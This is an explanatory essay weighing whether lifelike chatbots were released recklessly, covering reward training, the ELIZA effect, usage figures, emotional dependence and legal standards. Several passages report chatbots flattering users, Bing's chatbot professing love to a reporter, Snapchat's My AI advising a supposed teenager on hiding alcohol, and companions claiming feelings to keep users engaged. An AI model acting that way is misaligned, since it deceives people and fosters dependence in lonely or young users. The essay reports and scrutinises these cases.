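# Were lifelike chatbots released recklessly? Safeguards, emotional dependence and responsibility for harm

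## What lifelike chatbots are and how they reached the public

A lifelike chatbot, or anthropomorphic chatbot, is a conversational AI whose language, voice, memory or persona leads people to respond to it as they would to a person. Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT are well-known examples. Simple versions have existed since the 1960s. Since 2022, companies have made far more capable ones widely available, and some people now talk to them about loneliness, grief and their closest relationships. Critics say the companies released them recklessly, without adequate safeguards against emotional dependence. Defenders say that users benefit, that adults should be free to choose what they talk to, and that companies could learn about some of the risks only from real use.

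### How a chatbot comes to seem like a person

Today's lifelike chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that predict text. Engineers feed a model an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. In that text people complain, console, flirt, apologise and say "I", and a model that predicts such writing well can also produce it. For example, a sympathetic sentence is likely to follow one about a father's death, so the model can write one without anyone programming it to be sympathetic.

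A model at this stage is poor at conversation. It may continue a question with five more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Companies therefore train it further, first on sample dialogues and then on people's ratings. Raters see two answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The engineers then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

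This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, did much to make chatbots helpful and polite. It also trains them to match the raters' preferences, and people tend to like agreement. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, see commercial pressure towards sycophancy too, since companies gain when people stay longer and come back.

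Designers then add a persona, a memory and a voice. The persona is often just a written description of a name, temperament, backstory and way of talking, which the software places before the conversation, out of the user's sight. The same model can play a tax adviser or a jealous boyfriend, depending on the description. The underlying model does not change from one chat to the next, but the software can save notes on earlier chats and insert them into the text that the model processes next time, so that the chatbot can ask how a job interview went. Older voice systems used one program to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud, which lost the speaker's tone and left pauses of several seconds. GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented in 2024, processed sound directly and answered in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation.

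Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish between what designers and users contribute to the impression that a chatbot is humanlike. *Anthropomimesis* is the deliberate addition of humanlike cues, such as names, voices and emotional language, while *anthropomorphism* is the user's habit of reading a mind into the chatbot. A company controls the cues and can remove them, but it has much less control over the habit. Even a model without a name or a voice writes like a person, because it learned from people's writing.

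### The ELIZA effect

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions. The program searched each sentence for keywords, matched it to a template, swapped the pronouns and filled in a reply. A template of this kind turns "I am sad about my brother" into "How long have you been sad about your brother?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly know nothing about the world and still keep a conversation going.

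People's reactions to the program alarmed Weizenbaum. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with it. Some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy. Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of the rest of his career arguing that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can.

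Researchers now use the term ELIZA effect for users' tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Freire and colleagues discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a modern model. They are not persuaded that this makes the impression correct, because accuracy can fall over long conversations and a more consistent performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. The second point is the important one for the question of harm, because a better imitation has a stronger pull on the user whether or not the machine understands anything.

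"Delusional" was probably the wrong word for the secretary, because she knew that ELIZA was a program. A clear notice can correct someone who believes a chatbot is human, but a person who responds socially to what they know is a machine has made no such mistake. In experiments from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, as if to spare its feelings, even though they did not think it had any.

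Interviews with present-day users show the same double awareness. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 Chinese adults who had emotional relationships with chatbots, 35 of whom described the relationship as romantic. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having its own consciousness, and 14 acknowledged that it was a data-driven program. The researchers say many of these users willingly suspend disbelief. A label reading "this is an AI" therefore protects people from deception but may do little to limit attachment.

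### Companion apps, general-purpose assistants and the line of releases

A companion app is a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Replika, for instance, has offered a "friend" for free and a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor" to paying subscribers. People also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for emotional support.

The main releases in order:

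- **November 2017.** The company Luka releases Replika. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traced the idea to a chatbot she had built from a dead friend's text messages.
- **September 2022.** Two former Google engineers open Character.AI to the public. Users write personas and chat with those that others have written.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2024.** OpenAI presents GPT-4o and its fast, expressive voice, which reaches paying subscribers widely in September.
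- **April 2025.** OpenAI extends ChatGPT's memory, for paying subscribers, to all their past conversations.
- **July 2025.** xAI adds animated companions, one of them a flirtatious character called Ani, to its assistant Grok.
- **August 2025.** OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brings the old model back for paying subscribers within days after users protest.
- **September 2026.** Meta launches Muse, a personal agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks as well as talking. The AI Corner, in *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026), put its US mobile audience at an estimated 642,000 people a day within 12 days.
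- **December 2026.** OpenAI rolls out Dots, its own always-on agent, to paying subscribers worldwide.

Replika was sold as a friend from the start. ChatGPT launched as a text-only chatbot and gained voice and long-term memory over the next two and a half years, so the release date of each feature matters as well as its launch date. These dates don't show what each company knew at the time.

The two product types also overlap more than their marketing suggests. Shi and colleagues argue that people commonly stumble into emotional support while using a chatbot for something else. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague who caused it, gets a warm answer, and next time brings up the colleague first. Interviews by Chen and colleagues with people who had formed emotional bonds with chatbots are consistent with this. The participants most often used two general-purpose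 assistants, Doubao and DeepSeek, ahead of the companion app Talkie. The interviews show that a bond can form without a product built for it, but they cannot show how common such bonds are, because the researchers recruited only people who already had them, most of them young women.

### How many people use them, and for what

OpenAI counts about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, up from more than 900 million in February 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. This is the company's own count of activity and does not measure what people talk about. The public numbers for companion apps are cruder because they count downloads rather than users, and plenty of people try such an app only once. Chen and colleagues cite 220 million downloads worldwide by July 2025, 60 million of them in the first half of that year.

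*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. While 44% had used ChatGPT, only about one in ten or fewer had used Character.AI.

Shi and colleagues give two widely circulated figures that seem to contradict each other. Around 25% of US users have turned to AI for emotional support, while about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve it.

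The 25% figure needs correction. Its source, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2025), found that 24% of the US adults surveyed used language models for their mental health. That is a share of the whole sample, including people who don't use language models. The uses counted included learning therapy skills and supplementing existing therapy, as well as emotional support. Stade and colleagues warned that their sample probably contained too many technology adopters. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults, or about 5% to 6%, use language models for their mental health.

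Pew's numbers are firmer. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of all US adults said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the 10% is roughly one user in five. That is close to "around 25% of users", though the source of that figure doesn't supply this basis for it. The share using chatbots for emotional support or advice was higher among younger people, at one in five of all adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and 12% of teenagers in another Pew survey, reported in Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). All of these are self-reports, and "ever" includes both people who tried it once and people who do it every night.

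Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes an automated analysis of about 4.5 million chats, of which 2.9% were "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were requests for interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all chats. The analysis excluded story-writing. Because it counted chats and did not follow individual users, it could not show whether a small group accounted for most of the emotional chats.

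Both figures can be true at once. If a hundred people each have 25 chats a month, and a quarter of them have three emotional chats each, then 75 of the 2,500 chats, or 3%, are emotional. A company that cites the 3% to show that emotional use is marginal and a critic who cites the 25% to show that it is widespread may be describing the same people. The 3% also cannot be used as an estimate for Replika or Character.AI, where companionship and role-play are the main attraction.

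Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of one million sampled chats sought personal guidance. That category is broader than emotional use and includes questions such as whether to take a job or move house, so the rise from the earlier figure of 2.9% does not mean that emotional use doubled.

### What emotional dependence means

None of these figures measures emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that is both hard to give up and harmful to the user's wellbeing or human relationships. Someone who talks to Replika every evening and also sees friends at the weekend may be fond of it without being dependent on it.

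Researchers measure such ties with questionnaires, in which people rate how far statements about the chatbot apply to them. They based early versions on the psychology of attachment between people and asked, for example, whether users seek the AI out when upset and feel distress when they cannot reach it. Chen and colleagues instead turned recurring themes from their interviews into statements, tried these on 673 Chinese users, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to rate alike. The final questionnaire has twenty statements in four groups: emotional realism (the feeling that the AI's care is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

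A high score on this scale shows a strong bond but does not show harm, which is why the researchers call the scale neutral. The separation-anxiety questions come closest to measuring the "hard to give up" half of the definition. In the interviews, 33 of the 52 people described negative reactions when the AI became unavailable or lost its memory of them, and some spoke of profound grief. To measure the other half, researchers also have to track something like loneliness or time spent with other people, preferably more than once, since lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place. It therefore helps to check what a study means by "dependence". Chen and colleagues, for example, use "emotional dependence" more loosely than the definition above, as the name of an interview theme about leaning on the AI to manage daily feelings.

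### Negligence and recklessness

Much of the dispute over these products is about the difference between negligence and recklessness. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. Recklessness, the more serious charge, is knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk.

A driver whose brakes fail was negligent if she never had them serviced, even if she had no idea that anything was wrong, because a careful driver would have checked. She was reckless if a mechanic warned her that the brakes could go at any moment and she drove a full bus down a mountain the next day. But if she knew about the brakes and was taking a bleeding man to hospital with no other vehicle available, many people would say that she was not reckless, because the need justified the risk.

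A company that never asked whether lonely users would cling to its chatbot could be negligent, because Weizenbaum's warning had been in print for decades and a careful firm would arguably have asked. To call the company reckless, a critic has to show that people inside it knew of the danger, that the danger was substantial, and that the benefits they could expect did not justify it. General knowledge that people grow fond of talking machines seems insufficient to show this. A warning from the company's own staff about a specific product would be much stronger evidence.

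Timing matters for both charges because each concerns a decision at the time it was made. A safeguard added a year after release does not excuse the release, but it does not prove that the release was reckless either, since the company may have learned of the danger in between.

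## The case that companies were reckless

Put as an argument, the charge of recklessness has five premises:

1. The companies could foresee that some users would grow attached to lifelike chatbots, or lean on them in a crisis, and come to harm.
2. That harm could be serious.
3. Safer courses were open to the companies, and some of them were cheap.
4. The companies went ahead because they wanted to grow.
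5. The people they exposed to the risk included children and people in distress, who had not agreed to it.

Critics rarely state the argument in this form, and they emphasize different premises. All of them need the first two, because nobody can be reckless about a danger that was trivial or impossible to foresee. The other three are replies to excuses. In the example of the driver who rushes a bleeding man to hospital in a car with bad brakes, premise 3 is like the claim that another vehicle was available, and premise 4 is like the claim that nobody was bleeding. Premise 5 is a reply to the excuse that the passengers chose to get in.

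A company's desire to grow is weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems. Drug companies also want to grow, and a product released to make money can still do far more good than harm. A growth motive makes it more likely that a company dismissed a danger, but critics who call the risk unjustified also have to weigh it against the benefits.

Whether a company was legally reckless can depend on whether it actually foresaw the harm. Under *Recklessness* (2022), a Massachusetts jury instruction, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct made it "highly likely that someone would suffer serious injury or die", that the defendant knew or had reason to know the facts behind the risk, and that it disregarded the risk. A danger that would have been obvious to a reasonable company is enough. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, instead requires conscious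 disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm. According to *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, a law review article, courts have never applied that definition consistently. A company that gave no thought to lonely users might be reckless under the Massachusetts instruction but only negligent under the Restatement.

If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, it will harm about a hundred people among 100 million users. Serious injury to someone is then practically certain, even though the risk to each user is tiny. The same is true of ladders and cars, so scale alone can't make a release reckless. The argument has to depend on whether the company could have reduced the number of people harmed by taking reasonable precautions.

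Whether a chatbot harmed someone also depends on what the outcome is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two comparisons: a world without the AI companion, and a world in which the company designed it more responsibly. Imagine a lonely man who feels a little better for having a companion app, but who would have seen more of his sister if the app had encouraged him to. By Knox and colleagues' definition he has been harmed, even though he is better off than he would be without the app, because a better design would have helped him more. This definition is fair to the company only if the better design was available at the time. Otherwise, almost every product ever sold would count as having harmed its buyers.

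Some safer options were clearly available. In February 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and told him his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges in each session, as Claypool recounts in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023). The limit was simple, but it came after the public had started using the product. In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* (2025), Dignum, Ericson and Tucker also suggest daily caps, regular reminders that the chatbot is not a friend, and erasing past chats. They concede that such rules are only partial solutions, because frustrated users may find workarounds or move to providers without them.

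The main versions of the charge all assume foreseeable and serious harm. They differ in what else they need.

| Version | What else it needs | What would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike design is itself deceptive | Companies could leave out the misleading features | Users who know it is a machine are not deceived, or the features are necessary for the benefits |
| The design was acceptable but untested | A test could have found the danger before release | Companies did test properly, or no available test would have found it |
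| People used it as therapy without clinical checks | Companies could expect people to use it that way | Therapeutic use was a surprise, and companies responded properly once they knew |
| Companies offered it to minors | Companies could keep children out or give them a safer product | No workable protection existed, or the harm to minors was slight |
| Engagement optimisation rewards attachment | Companies put growth ahead of users' interests | Companies did not reward engagement, or people stay mainly because the product helps them |

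### Humanlike design as deception

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), Tufts University philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for human to forged money. A forged banknote cheats the person who accepts it and also makes everyone trust real notes a little less. Dennett feared that counterfeit people would similarly damage human trust and eventually democracy. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others, to watermark AI output as banknotes are watermarked, and to hold companies liable for any misuse of their products.

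Dennett's argument is about impostors, so it only partly applies to a product like Replika. A woman who picked her companion's name and face knows that it is not a person, so she would learn nothing new from a watermark. Daily Nous points out that Dennett also said little about the effects on people's private lives.

Claypool's report for the American consumer group Public Citizen extends the idea to people who know they are talking to a machine. It relies on a broad notion of deception, close to the one in *AI Deception* (2023), in which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. Here, the false belief is that a mind behind the words feels or understands something. Claypool lists features that encourage this belief, including the word "I", pauses and "ums", realistic voices, emojis, opinions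 and personal anecdotes. He argues that companies can remove all of these features, and that many keep them because people trust humanlike products more and keep using them.

Claypool objects to humanlike features that add little or no usefulness and make a product seem to have feelings it lacks. He does not object to those with a good purpose, such as the human voice of a satnav that reads directions aloud. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, similarly argues that a companion can offer emotional support without adding "I also feel that way sometimes". Like Claypool, she thinks disclosure is not enough.

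Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, set out four levels. At level 0, a machine makes no humanlike claims. At level 1, it has humanlike features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine, which Babel and colleagues think should be the norm. At level 2, it talks as if it had aims of its own and lets users draw their own conclusions, like an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" At level 3, it claims to have emotions, desires or a lasting self, which they would allow only in rare cases such as talking someone out of suicide. Many companion apps are at level 3 by this standard.

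Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act, yet they also apply the word to designers who make a product humanlike without meaning to mislead anyone. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 ethics studies in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* and found no verdict for or against humanlike design as such. Marchegiani, one of the philosophers they discuss, doubts that humanlike design always counts as deception, because deception may require an intention to mislead. Coeckelbergh, another, sees nothing necessarily wrong with an illusion that people enter knowingly, for instance as entertainment.

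In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) develop this into a full alternative, in which talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe and the text on the screen is a prop, like the cup that becomes a stethoscope when children play doctor. People can cry over a character in a novel without believing the character exists. One woman with a chatbot partner compared the experience to reading romance books. Another did not think her chatbot boyfriend was real, but said "the effects that he has on my life are real".

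Critics can answer that people may feel cared for by a chatbot even when they know it cannot care. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, call this an *alief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. Claypool makes much the same point with the phrase "dishonest anthropomorphism", which the scholars Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong use for the abuse of people's tendency to treat machines as human.

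If that is right, though, the wrong is closer to exploitation than to deception, because the user's beliefs were true. The deception charge then holds for a chatbot that insists it is human, and perhaps for one that claims to suffer when a trusting user leaves. It is much less convincing as a charge against every chatbot that uses the word "I". Proving deception would also show only that a company was dishonest. To show that it was reckless, critics still have to show that it knew people were likely to be badly hurt.

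### Released without testing

A critic can accept humanlike chatbots and still object to how companies introduced them. Claypool called the spread of AI friends and partners "a massive experiment" on the public, and asked for rigorous safety testing before the release of any system built to imitate a social relationship. Several of the studies that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed similarly recommend trying the product in a closed setting first and checking specifically whether people become dependent on it.

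The charge that companies released untested products is strongest for dangers that a short test would have exposed, and weaker for dependence. A tester posing as a 13-year-old can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives bad advice. Dependence may take months to develop, so a company would have had to follow volunteers for that long and compare them with people who did not use the product. That was possible in 2022, though slow. Ferrario and colleagues found many calls for evaluation but few worked-out methods, even in studies published by late 2025.

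*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, Ramos, treats chatbots as a form of care that companies never checked. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by treatment.) A new drug must go through laboratory research, randomised trials and expert review before it reaches patients, and is monitored afterwards. Frances and Ramos argue that chatbots went through nothing comparable, that OpenAI involved no mental health professionals in training ChatGPT, and that companies neither track nor openly report the harm. They regard people who use chatbots for therapy as experimental subjects who never gave informed consent, and call putting engagement first "a reckless clinical decision".

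They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. They collected incidents from academic databases, news reports and technology journalism between November 2024 and July 2025. Such incidents can show that a kind of harm occurs, but not how often. They also think chatbots make excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress or mild problems. That is a large concession, because a drug that helps most patients but endangers a few may still be approved, with warnings and restrictions.

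Their article also makes two different claims about what OpenAI foresaw. It opens by saying that the company did not anticipate ChatGPT's popularity as a psychotherapist, and later says that the danger to some users should have been apparent to chatbots' creators "and probably was". These could both be true, since engineers may know that a model agrees too readily without expecting suicidal people to confide in it. But if OpenAI did not anticipate this use, the launch in November 2022 looks more negligent than reckless. The charge of recklessness is stronger for the period after the company could see people using ChatGPT as a therapist.

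The case is stronger still for a chatbot that presents itself as a therapist. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that Character.AI's "Psychologist" had 176.2 million conversations at the time of the study, so the company can hardly call this use unexpected. The paper gave the three chatbots it examined, including this one, high ratings 89% of the time for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but only 50% of the time for privacy. These ratings are better than Frances and Ramos would lead one to expect. But the study involved no patients, so it could not show whether anyone got better or worse.

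Companies that make general-purpose assistants can reply that these are not medical products. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society argue that a chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation should meet certain basic duties whether or not anyone calls the conversation therapy. This seems right for conversations about suicide, where the stakes are the same whatever the product is called. It does not follow that a company should have to run a trial like those required for drugs before its chatbot may console someone after a bad day at work.

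### Offered to minors

The charge is hardest to answer in its narrowest form, which leaves adults free to talk to whatever they like and objects only to companies letting children use the chatbots. An adult may knowingly enter a game of make-believe and accept its risks. A 13-year-old may not understand those risks, and the law does not generally treat a child's agreement as equal to an adult's. *Move fast and break people?* (Bakir and McStay, 2025) examines Character.AI with this kind of problem in mind. According to Ferrario and colleagues, Bakir and McStay accept that an illusion can be harmless when it is consensual and without malign intent, but want disclosures and time limits suited to the user's age, and human review when software detects that a child may be too attached.

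Warnings about the risks to children came early. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, citing "factual risks to children" and replies unsuitable for their age. Around the same time Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers, introduced a chatbot called My AI. Claypool cites tests by a *Washington Post* columnist in which My AI told a user posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol. Any tester posing as a teenager could have found this before release, so the example supports the complaints about both testing and minors.

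Later companies had less excuse, because they could see what was wrong with some of their choices without a theory of attachment. Knox and colleagues cite a finding that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children. They also note that when xAI added a sexually explicit companion to the Grok app in 2025, the iPhone version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up.

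It is less clear how many children were at risk. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate from the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. That figure measures use, and most of these teenagers may be all right. The charge also does not cover adults in distress, who can legally consent but may be in a poor state to judge. As the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told Fortune (2025), many customers turn to AI because they are already struggling, and "their vulnerability makes it more likely that something will go wrong".

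### When attachment pays

Some critics give an economic explanation for why companies might have taken such risks. Muldoon and Parke describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in which a lonely person uses a companion app to feel less lonely, but the company can earn more if the person keeps needing it. The app remembers what the user tells it and adapts to their style, so the relationship feels closer over time and becomes harder to replace. The Center for Humane Technology's *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?* points out that longer conversations also produce more data, which the company can use to improve its model.

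In some cases the incentive is direct. Claypool describes CarynAI, a chatbot version of a social media influencer, which cost $1 a minute. Its makers promoted it as a step towards curing loneliness, but they would presumably have lost customers who stopped being lonely. Knox and colleagues name XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

Frances and Ramos go much further, claiming that maximising engagement has been the highest priority in *all* programming of large language models. They don't establish this, and Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose models from their argument because the financial incentives are markedly different. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and talks all night uses more computing power but brings in no more money that month. The company still wants that subscriber to renew, so it has some incentive to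 maximise engagement, but a weaker one than if it charged by the minute.

Having an incentive also doesn't prove that a company acted on it. Muldoon and Parke accept that users' and companies' interests partly overlap, since people pay for things they value, and someone may come back every evening because the chatbot helps. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the causal links they draw from commercial pressure to harm are mostly hypotheses. To support a charge of recklessness, critics need evidence of particular decisions, such as the choices behind the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, or a company ignoring warnings from its own safety staff.

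### Doesn't every new medium cause alarm?

Defenders of the companies have a general reason to distrust these criticisms, because people have made similar ones before. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, reports spread that young men were killing themselves in imitation of its hero. In the 1990s, children grieved when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. Voinea and colleagues quote the view that blaming AI companies is "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that some of the hostility to counterfeit people comes from a highly educated elite whose privileges AI threatens, though it also finds legitimate reasons for concern.

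The critics' motives are weak evidence against their claims, because a professor who feels threatened can still be right. The history is a better objection, because it gives a reason to expect that some of the alarm is overblown and to ask for more evidence than a collection of terrible stories.

Critics reply that a chatbot differs importantly from a novel because it answers back. A reader of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* cannot have a conversation with Prince Myshkin. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. Voinea and colleagues describe a woman who gave ChatGPT the role of her boyfriend and told it about her life and fantasies. ChatGPT added details of its own, and together they built a story out of her real life. Dignum and colleagues similarly argue that social media, smartphones and the Tamagotchi do not engage people in dialogue that feels as personal as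 a chatbot's.

This shows that the old cases are a poor guide, but it doesn't show that chatbots are worse. A program that can respond to despair can deepen it, but unlike *Werther*, it can also give the number of a crisis line. We can learn little from past scares about novels about which happens more often.

The comparison does support the critics on responsibility. Goethe could not see who was reading or change the ending for a reader in trouble. Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies can monitor use and alter a chatbot after release, so they are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even though they cannot control every sentence it produces. This argument is stronger when applied to what a company did after watching people use its product for a year than to what it did on launch day.

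## The case that release was justified by benefit and user choice

Defenders of the releases can accept that companies foresaw some harm, because going ahead is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. They give four reasons for thinking it was justified. Adults are entitled to choose their own relationships and comforts. Many users have no affordable or available human support. Some risks appear only in real use, so the responsible course is to release in stages and correct mistakes. And restrictions burden many people to protect a few.

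### Adults may choose their own comforts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the argument from choice. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that people should be able to use the company's tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, he wrote, but it should flirt with an adult who asks it to. The company's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults". A month later, Altman answered critics of OpenAI's plan to allow erotica by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the policy to the age limits on R-rated films.

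The argument for user choice goes back at least to *On Liberty* (1859), in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. Philosophers call interference for someone's own good paternalism. A woman who spends her evenings with Replika harms nobody else, and she can probably judge what those evenings are worth to her better than a regulator can.

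Mill made an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, which protects people who don't know what they are doing or can't control it. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. Altman's position allows soft paternalism. According to Futurism, he said that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. He also said that treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*. His disagreement with moderate critics is therefore mostly about how many users don't know what they are doing or can't control it.

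### People with nobody else to talk to

Even the psychiatrist Allen Frances, one of the industry's harshest critics, accepts part of the argument that chatbots meet a need. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), he and Noorily write that companion chatbots can ease loneliness among isolated and homebound people, help older people manage medication and appointments, and give people with autism or social anxiety a safe place to practise conversation. They also warn that people who replace human company with a chatbot may find it harder to return to human company.

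Some users make the stronger claim that a chatbot can meet emotional needs that other people can't. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a Chinese user who wrote that many people's emotional needs have become so intense that "no living person can bear them". A reply with more than 16,000 likes compared this to the role religion used to play.

People who are distressed in the middle of the night often have nobody to talk to except a chatbot. Defenders of release can therefore reasonably object when critics compare the chatbot with a good therapist whom the user can't afford. But a safer chatbot would have been just as cheap and just as available at night, so users' need for support justifies releasing a particular product only if a safer one would have helped fewer people.

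The people who need a chatbot most, because they are lonely, ill or poor, have the fewest other options and may be least able to judge whether to use one, which weakens the argument from choice. Defenders can reply that a choice between few options is still a choice, and that removing one leaves the person with even fewer. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have made the chatbot safer.

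### Learning from real use

Before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that it had learned far more about safety by deploying its models than it could have through research alone. Customers had often misused its language models in ways other than those the company feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, makes a principle of iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in stages to learn its risks from real use and correct them. The company says that if AI improves step by step, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and puts the benefits in people's hands.

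Dependence seems a good example of a risk that needs this treatment, because it develops too slowly for a short test to detect. A company that waited until it understood every such risk might wait a very long time and then release a much more capable system to people who had never used a weaker one.

Critics of the March 2025 post mostly had other dangers in mind, but their objections apply here too. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that the post treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that its approach was "otherwise, just keep shipping". He pointed to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, sharing lessons at each stage. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them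 are small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". All three comments appear in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

A company also learns from deployment only about the things it looks for. OpenAI's post sorts the failures the company expects into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, and doesn't mention emotional dependence.

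### Protecting a few at the expense of many

Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's tighter content rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users". Altman also told the technology newsletter Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of people have parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments, like a fan's to a celebrity) with chatbots.

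Suppose that two in every thousand users would become dependent on a chatbot, and that a one-hour daily limit would prevent one of those cases. The limit would also interrupt everyone else who wanted to talk for longer, including novelists and insomniacs. Whether it is justified depends on how bad the harm is and how much the other users lose. Showing a crisis-line number to someone who mentions suicide barely affects other users, while a ban takes the whole product away from them. The argument from benefit and user choice is therefore much stronger against bans and blanket limits than against targeted safeguards.

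*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation, but argues that many bills copy measures that were ineffective for social media. Ambrose's list of things to avoid includes age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits, warning labels, scapegoating sycophancy and perpetuating the "addiction" narrative.

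Whether heavy use is called an addiction matters because the label seems to justify measures such as time limits, which would be treatment for an addiction but interference with a hobby. Ambrose would start with parents, who could set limits themselves and switch off notifications. But rejecting the label doesn't settle whether some users are emotionally dependent, and parental controls don't help lonely adults.

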